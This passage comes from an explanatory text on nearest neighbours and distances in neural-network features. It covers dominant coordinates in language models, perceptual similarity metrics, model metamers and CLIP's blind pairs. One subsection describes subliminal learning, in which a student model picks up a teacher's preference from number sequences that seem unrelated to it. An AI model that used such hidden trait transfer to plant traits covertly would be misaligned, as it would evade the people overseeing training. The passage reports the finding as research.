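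A large constant value in one coordinate would push all similarities towards 1 but have little effect on the order of the neighbours. The order changes when the large coordinate also varies from word to word. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the coordinates that contributed most to the similarities and measured how much of the variation in the original similarities the remaining coordinates could explain.

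| Hidden states | After removing one coordinate | After removing three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, final layer | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, final layer | 21% | 21% |
| RoBERTa, final layer | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, final layer | 3% | 2% |
| Word2Vec (one fixed vector per word) | 99.8% | 99.3% |

In XLNet's final layer, the similarities depended almost entirely on one of 768 coordinates, and Euclidean distance had much the same problem. Yet setting the dominant coordinates to zero barely changed the word predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. In BERT, the gap between these coordinates' effect on similarity and their effect on predictions was smaller. Across the four models, the dominant coordinates responded strongly to full stops or to the first position in the text. Two hidden states could therefore be neighbours because of punctuation or position, and their closeness could have little bearing on what the model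 would predict next.

The simplest correction is to standardise each coordinate:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the coordinate's mean and standard deviation over a large sample of text. Suppose the first of three coordinates has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, while the other two have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table compares a query at (30, 1, 1) with two stored states.

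| Stored state | Cosine similarity | After standardising |
|---|---|---|
| (30, −1, −1) | 0.996 | −0.33 |
| (5, 1, 1) | 0.974 | 0.14 |

Standardising reverses the order, because the two small coordinates now count as much as the large one. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also varied the most. Like whitening, standardising does not recover a uniquely correct distance, and it can inflate coordinates that the model never uses. Before relying on raw cosine similarity in a newer model, one can check it directly by applying the contribution formula to a sample of word pairs.

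### A preference learned from numbers

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of a teacher model from training data that seem unrelated to that trait. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (November 2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues used nearest neighbours to test whether a trait learned from text would also affect how a model represents images. Their model was Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes both.

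The teacher was this model, instructed to love a particular animal, such as the owl. It continued random sequences of numbers, and Amjith and colleagues discarded every reply that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on 100,000 of the remaining examples. They froze the part of the student that first processes images, and the training data contained no images.

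The neighbour test compared the student's representations of 100 images of scenes and clouds with the original model's representations of 240 photos, 60 each of owls, cats, eagles and other animals. For each image, it found the ten most similar photos. The share of these neighbours that showed the student's own animal was 6.24 percentage points higher than for students of the other two animals, or about 0.6 extra photos in every ten. This comparison between students shows that the change is specific to the animal, but it doesn't measure how far the share rose above that of the original model. The search used cosine similarity, so it would be worth repeating with standardised coordinates.

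Most of the effect came from one constant shift. Amjith and colleagues averaged the student's change over the words of its text input and added this single vector to the original model's image representations. This vector alone produced a gain of 7.65 points, while the rest of the student's change produced a loss of 1.11. Training had therefore moved all the images in roughly the same direction, rather than linking particular clouds to owls.

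Students' image representations shifted similarly whether their teachers loved or hated owls or the colour crimson. But in text, students named crimson as their favourite colour in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it, compared with 3% when the teacher hated it.

A shift in representation also did not always change what the model helped to produce. Amjith and colleagues used the students to process the text prompts for an image generator. With the prompt "My favorite cute creature.", cat students raised the share of cat pictures by 8.9 percentage points. Colour students had shifted their image representations about as far as animal students, but their colour covered only 0.6 percentage points more of the generated pictures. A weak change across the whole prompt could alter the animal, but altering a colour required a strong change at one word, such as "dress".

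The generator uses only the representations of the prompt's words, so the neighbours of cloud pictures could not have caused the extra cats. To test whether the shift in image representations seen in the neighbour counts affects behaviour, Amjith and colleagues showed the students pictures in which an animal gradually became clearer. Students tended to name their own animal earlier than other students did. Subtracting the constant vector from the image representations removed 40% of this bias, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length. Adding the constant vector to the original model produced 56% of the bias.

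## Where a network's distances match human judgement and where they do not

A network's neighbours can also be compared with people's judgements of how alike two images look. Engineers want a formula that predicts these judgements, for example to check whether a compressed photograph still looks like the original. Pixel distance predicts them poorly, because blurring a photograph changes its pixels little but its appearance a lot.

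### Which of two copies looks closer

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) tested whether distances in feature space match human judgement better. They collected 484,000 human judgements on image patches of 64 by 64 pixels. Each time, a person saw an original patch and two altered copies and chose the copy closer to the original. Some alterations were simple distortions such as noise, blur and compression, and others imitated the errors of neural networks. Others still came from real programs that sharpen images, fill in video frames or colour black-and-white pictures.

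Their measure, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), runs both patches through a trained convolutional network and compares the features at several layers:

d(x, x₀) = sum over layers of the average over positions of ‖w ⊙ (y − y₀)‖²

Here y and y₀ are the two patches' features at one position, rescaled to length one. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each channel's difference by that channel's weight in w. If every weight is 1, each term is twice the cosine distance. For example, if a position has two channels, with values (3, 4) in the original and (4, 3) in the copy, rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

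The table gives the percentage of human choices that each measure matched. SSIM and FSIM are older formulas that compare local structure, and BiGAN is a network that learned to generate images without labels.

| Measure | Distortions | Real programs | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 68.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 69.7 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| FSIM | 70.0 | 60.6 | 63.8 |
| Network with random weights | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
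| BiGAN | 76.4 | 64.4 | 68.4 |
| AlexNet, trained to classify | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| AlexNet, with w fitted to the judgements | 78.7 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| AlexNet, all weights adjusted to the judgements | 80.6 | 64.3 | 69.7 |
| Another person | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

Pixel distance agrees with a person's judgements less than another person does. The ordinary classifier closed about half of that gap, although nobody had trained it to match human judgements. BiGAN, which was trained without labels, did almost as well, while a network with random weights barely beat pixel distance. So a network needs some training to do this well, but it doesn't have to be trained on classification.

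A measure can score higher than the human score. If four out of five people prefer one copy, two randomly chosen people agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a measure that picks the popular copy matches 80% of the choices. By the same calculation, a perfect measure would score between 74% and 85% on the whole test.

Adjusting all of AlexNet's weights improved its score on the kinds of distortion it had trained on but lowered its score on the output of real programs. Fitting only w, the weights on the channels, was safer. About half of these weights were zero after fitting, so those channels did not help to predict people's choices, though the classifier may still need them.

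Better classifiers do not always have distances that match human judgement better. Among networks similar to AlexNet, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between classification scores and agreement with people. But *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites a 2022 study by Kumar and colleagues in which the correlation could be negative. One plausible reason is that a classifier can improve by discarding visible differences between images of the same class.

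### Pose, layout and the number of objects

LPIPS compares small patches, so it is a poor measure of whether two pictures show the same pose or arrangement. To build a test for such differences, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 100,000 triplets, each with a reference image and two variations produced from the same prompt. People chose the variation more similar to the reference, and the researchers kept the 20,019 triplets that had at least six votes, all for the same variation.

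| Measure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| SSIM | 57.3% |
| LPIPS | 70.7% |
| Masked autoencoder, ViT-B | 82.1% |
| CLIP | 83.1% |
| DISTS (a later measure of structure and texture) | 86.0% |
| DINO | 90.1% |
| DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP combined | 90.8% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% |

CLIP is a network trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors, and OpenCLIP is an open-source version. DreamSim joins the features of the three networks and adjusts under 1% of their weights. Its training loss on a triplet falls to zero once the variation that people chose is closer to the reference than the other variation by at least 0.05 in cosine distance. DreamSim's score is not comparable with those in the previous table, because the unanimity rule removed about four-fifths of the triplets, including those on which people disagreed.

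The masked autoencoders did surprisingly well. The largest agreed with people on 83.5% of the triplets, although a k-NN vote on an autoencoder of the same size had identified ImageNet classes poorly. All three images in a triplet came from the same prompt, so features that only group images by class would not help here. Features can therefore be poor for finding images of the same class but good for judging which of two similar images looks more like a third.

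People also preferred DreamSim's neighbours. For images in unusual styles, such as sketches and cartoons, they chose its search results 36.8% of the time, compared with 28.7% for OpenCLIP and 19.5% for DINO. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared pairs of crops from one original texture with pairs made of a crop and a generated imitation. DreamSim was more consistent than LPIPS and DISTS in rating the two original crops as closer.

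DreamSim's training lowered its agreement with people on THINGS, a dataset in which people pick the odd one out from different kinds of object. CLIP and OpenCLIP agreed with people more often on this task. So there is no single human standard of similarity for a network to match. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this by asking whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle.

### Different inputs at the same point

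A feature-space distance can rank altered copies of a photograph much as people do and still be almost zero for two completely different images. The penultimate layer usually holds far fewer numbers than the image has pixel values, so many images must map to almost the same point. Their closeness matches human judgement if people would recognise the same thing in them.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated such images in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system processes in the same way. To make one, the researchers recorded a photograph's activations at one stage of a network, then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations. They accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's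 far better than two random images' activations match each other, and the network gave it the same label as the photograph. Groups of about 20 people then sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories.

| Network | How well people recognised the metamers |
|---|---|
| Ten standard image classifiers | Less well at later stages, close to chance at the last ones |
| Four self-supervised networks | Close to chance at the end, though some did better in the middle |
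| Classifiers trained to rely less on texture | No better than ordinary classifiers |
| Adversarially trained classifiers | Clearly better, but still worse than photographs at late stages |
| AlexNet with filters that reduce aliasing | Much better at middle stages, with little gain at the end |

Many late-stage metamers looked like noise. Two speech-recognition networks gave a similar result when people had to identify a word out of 793 possibilities.

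These images show that an input's neighbours can completely fail to describe it. A metamer of a dog photograph is almost exactly as far from every training image as the photograph is, at the matched stage and every later one. A neighbour search at the matched stage would return much the same dogs for both images, and the neighbour vote would match the network's label. A distance check there would not flag the metamer either. The two images can still differ at earlier stages, so a check across all layers, such as Papernot and McDaniel's, has a better chance of detecting the metamer.

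Other networks also failed to recognise most late-stage metamers from standard networks. Across 219 stages of the image networks, people's recognition of metamers correlated strongly with recognition by networks other than the one that produced them. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network, rather than something every good classifier must ignore.

Resistance to adversarial attack does not guarantee recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between resistance to attack and metamer recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted attacks equally well. People recognised the metamers of one far better than those of the other.

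One objection is that human vision may have equally strange metamers, which nobody can generate without access to the brain's internal responses. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture greatly reduced the problem in networks, so it is not unavoidable in recognition. A later method, *MAME*, adds human feedback to the search for metamers. Because the metamers come from a deliberate search that starts with noise, they prove that such images exist, but not that a network's neighbours often mislead people about ordinary photographs.

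### Photographs that CLIP places together

Ordinary photographs can cause a milder version of the problem. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched ImageNet and a collection of web images for pairs that CLIP places close together despite clear visual differences. They used DINOv2, a successor to DINO that learns from images alone, as an initial substitute for a human viewer, and selected pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. They then inspected the pairs and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of them, such as whether a dog is facing left or right.

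Many multimodal language models use CLIP to process images. A model got credit for a pair of images only if it answered correctly for both, so random guessing would score 25%. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored higher, and GPT-4V was still more than 50 percentage points behind people. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, so they got between 91% and 96% of the pairs right.

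The next table shows the results when the group changed the image features in LLaVA, an open model. The last column reports a separate test of how well the model follows instructions.

| Model and image features | Pairs right | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, CLIP | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| LLaVA, 25% CLIP and 75% DINOv2 | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| LLaVA, DINOv2 | 13.4% | 68.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, CLIP | 24.7% | 84.7 |
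| LLaVA-1.5, CLIP and DINOv2 side by side | 28.0% | 82.7 |

A score of 5.5% is far below chance, but we would expect a low score if the model treats the two images alike. A model that answers "left" for both dogs gets one right and one wrong, so it scores zero for the pair.

The closeness of two images in CLIP's space does not prove that its features lack the detail that distinguishes them. At the same image resolution, the original LLaVA scored 6.0% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%, although both used CLIP. The improvement must have come from the rest of the model and its training, so CLIP's features contained more of the detail than the original LLaVA used. Also, the search compared one vector per image, while LLaVA receives hundreds of vectors, each from a different part of the image.

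Larger versions of CLIP had similar difficulties. Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine kinds, with 15 pairs of each, and had ten CLIP-type models match images to short descriptions. The version of CLIP used in the search got 19.3% of the pairs right, the best model 39.3%, and one with five billion weights 33.3%. No model exceeded 26.7% on orientation, while several reached 66.7% on colour. Each pair is worth 6.7 points within its kind, so small differences between models on a single kind mean little. The version used in the search scored low partly because the search selected pairs that it confuses, so the other models' failures are better evidence of a general weakness.

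Retraining can reduce the weakness. *un²CLIP* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP using a generator that turns CLIP vectors back into images, and it scored higher on average on these pairs than the original models and earlier fine-tuning methods. Newer multimodal models have also improved on other visual tests. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 scored 42%, 71% and 65% on three groups of tasks, while GPT-5.5 scored 56%, 85% and 84%. These tasks differ from the CLIP pairs, so the scores do not show whether the newer models still confuse the pairs that CLIP does.

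### Sensible neighbours and the wrong reasons

If a network discards the direction in which a dog faces, dogs facing left and right will be neighbours and get the same label. The neighbours then predict the label well, but the dog's direction cannot be inferred from them. More generally, the distances reflect only the differences that the network keeps, so neighbours can be an excellent guide to the network's decision while being a poor guide to what the input contains.

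Viewers are more likely to misinterpret neighbours that look sensible. If a search for a dog facing left returns ten more dogs facing left, this does not show that the network registers direction. The dogs may be close because of their breed or the grass behind them, just as the basketball players closest to the photograph of Obama shared several features with it. A simple test is to mirror the photograph and search again. If the same dogs come back, their direction did not make them close. Fu and colleagues did something similar with DreamSim's triplets and found that mirroring the reference image changed DreamSim's choices less than removing colour or shading did.

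Even a feature that the network uses may have little effect on the distances. Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute several features of the same input, so they knew what each network had to represent. Some features were simple, while one of the harder ones depended on the sum of four binary values. After a network had learned all of them, its representations still reflected some features more strongly than others. The imbalance depended on how complex a feature was, when the network learned it, how common it was in the data and where it came in the output sequence.

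Distances in feature space can mislead about how much each property matters to a network's outputs. Suppose a network reports both the colour and the shape of an object. Its first coordinate is 3 for red and −3 for blue, and its second is 1 for a circle and −1 for a square. The final layer divides the first coordinate by three, so both reports are equally certain. A red circle at (3, 1) is 2 units from a red square and 6 from a blue circle. Judging by these distances alone, someone would think that colour matters three times as much as shape, although the network reports both equally well. Probes can mislead in the opposite direction, by finding information that a network does not use.

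*Representation biases* (2025) examines the causes. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and the features they learn first tend to dominate. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the order of learning did not explain all of it. The features also differ in how they can be represented. The natural ways to represent a linear feature are all equivalent up to a linear transformation, but a nonlinear feature can have several forms that are not, so two networks can compute the same hard feature and still look different when their representations are compared. The paper also cites similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

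### Training features to fit human judgements

Adjusting features to match human judgements can make them less useful for other tasks. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) found that a simple adjustment changed the local structure of the representations so much that it harmed performance on later tasks. They therefore changed the global arrangement while preserving the local one, which considerably improved learning from a few examples and anomaly detection. If the local structure stays the same, an image should keep most of its nearest neighbours, even when whole groups of images move closer together or farther apart. The features can then fit human judgements better overall without making the nearest examples a better explanation of the network's decisions.

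A follow-up, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), trained a teacher model to imitate human judgements, then transferred the structure of its features to other vision models. It also collected a new set of human judgements, called Levels, that ranges from fine distinctions to broad ones. This range matters because DreamSim's training improved agreement with humans on appearance but reduced it on broader categories.

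The training objective can also bring features closer to human perception without using any human judgements. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks both to classify images and to estimate how probable each image is. Both tasks use the same logits, since the sum of their exponentials is proportional to the image's probability. A number α sets the weight of the second task, from 0 for classification only to 1 for probability estimation only.

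They trained 11 networks with different values of α and compared them with people on six tests. The best value was always between the extremes, ranging from about 0.3 for attending to the same parts of an image as people do to 0.8 for matching how people's answers split on ambiguous pictures. On the patches of Zhang and colleagues, the network with α = 0.6 chose the closer copy more accurately than any other model compared. On a related test, in which people say whether a copy looks any different from the original, it scored 57.5%, just below the best ordinary classifier's 58.4%.

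The comparison is cleaner than most because the architecture and data stay fixed, but the best α falling between the extremes on all six tests is weaker evidence than it may seem. Nine of the 11 settings lie between the extremes, so if the best one were random for each test, it would fall there on all six about 30% of the time. The network with α = 1 is also not trained to classify, which puts it at a disadvantage on the tests that require a class label. The differences between the tests are harder to dismiss, since a network would need a much lower α to attend to the same parts of an image as people than to share their uncertainty.
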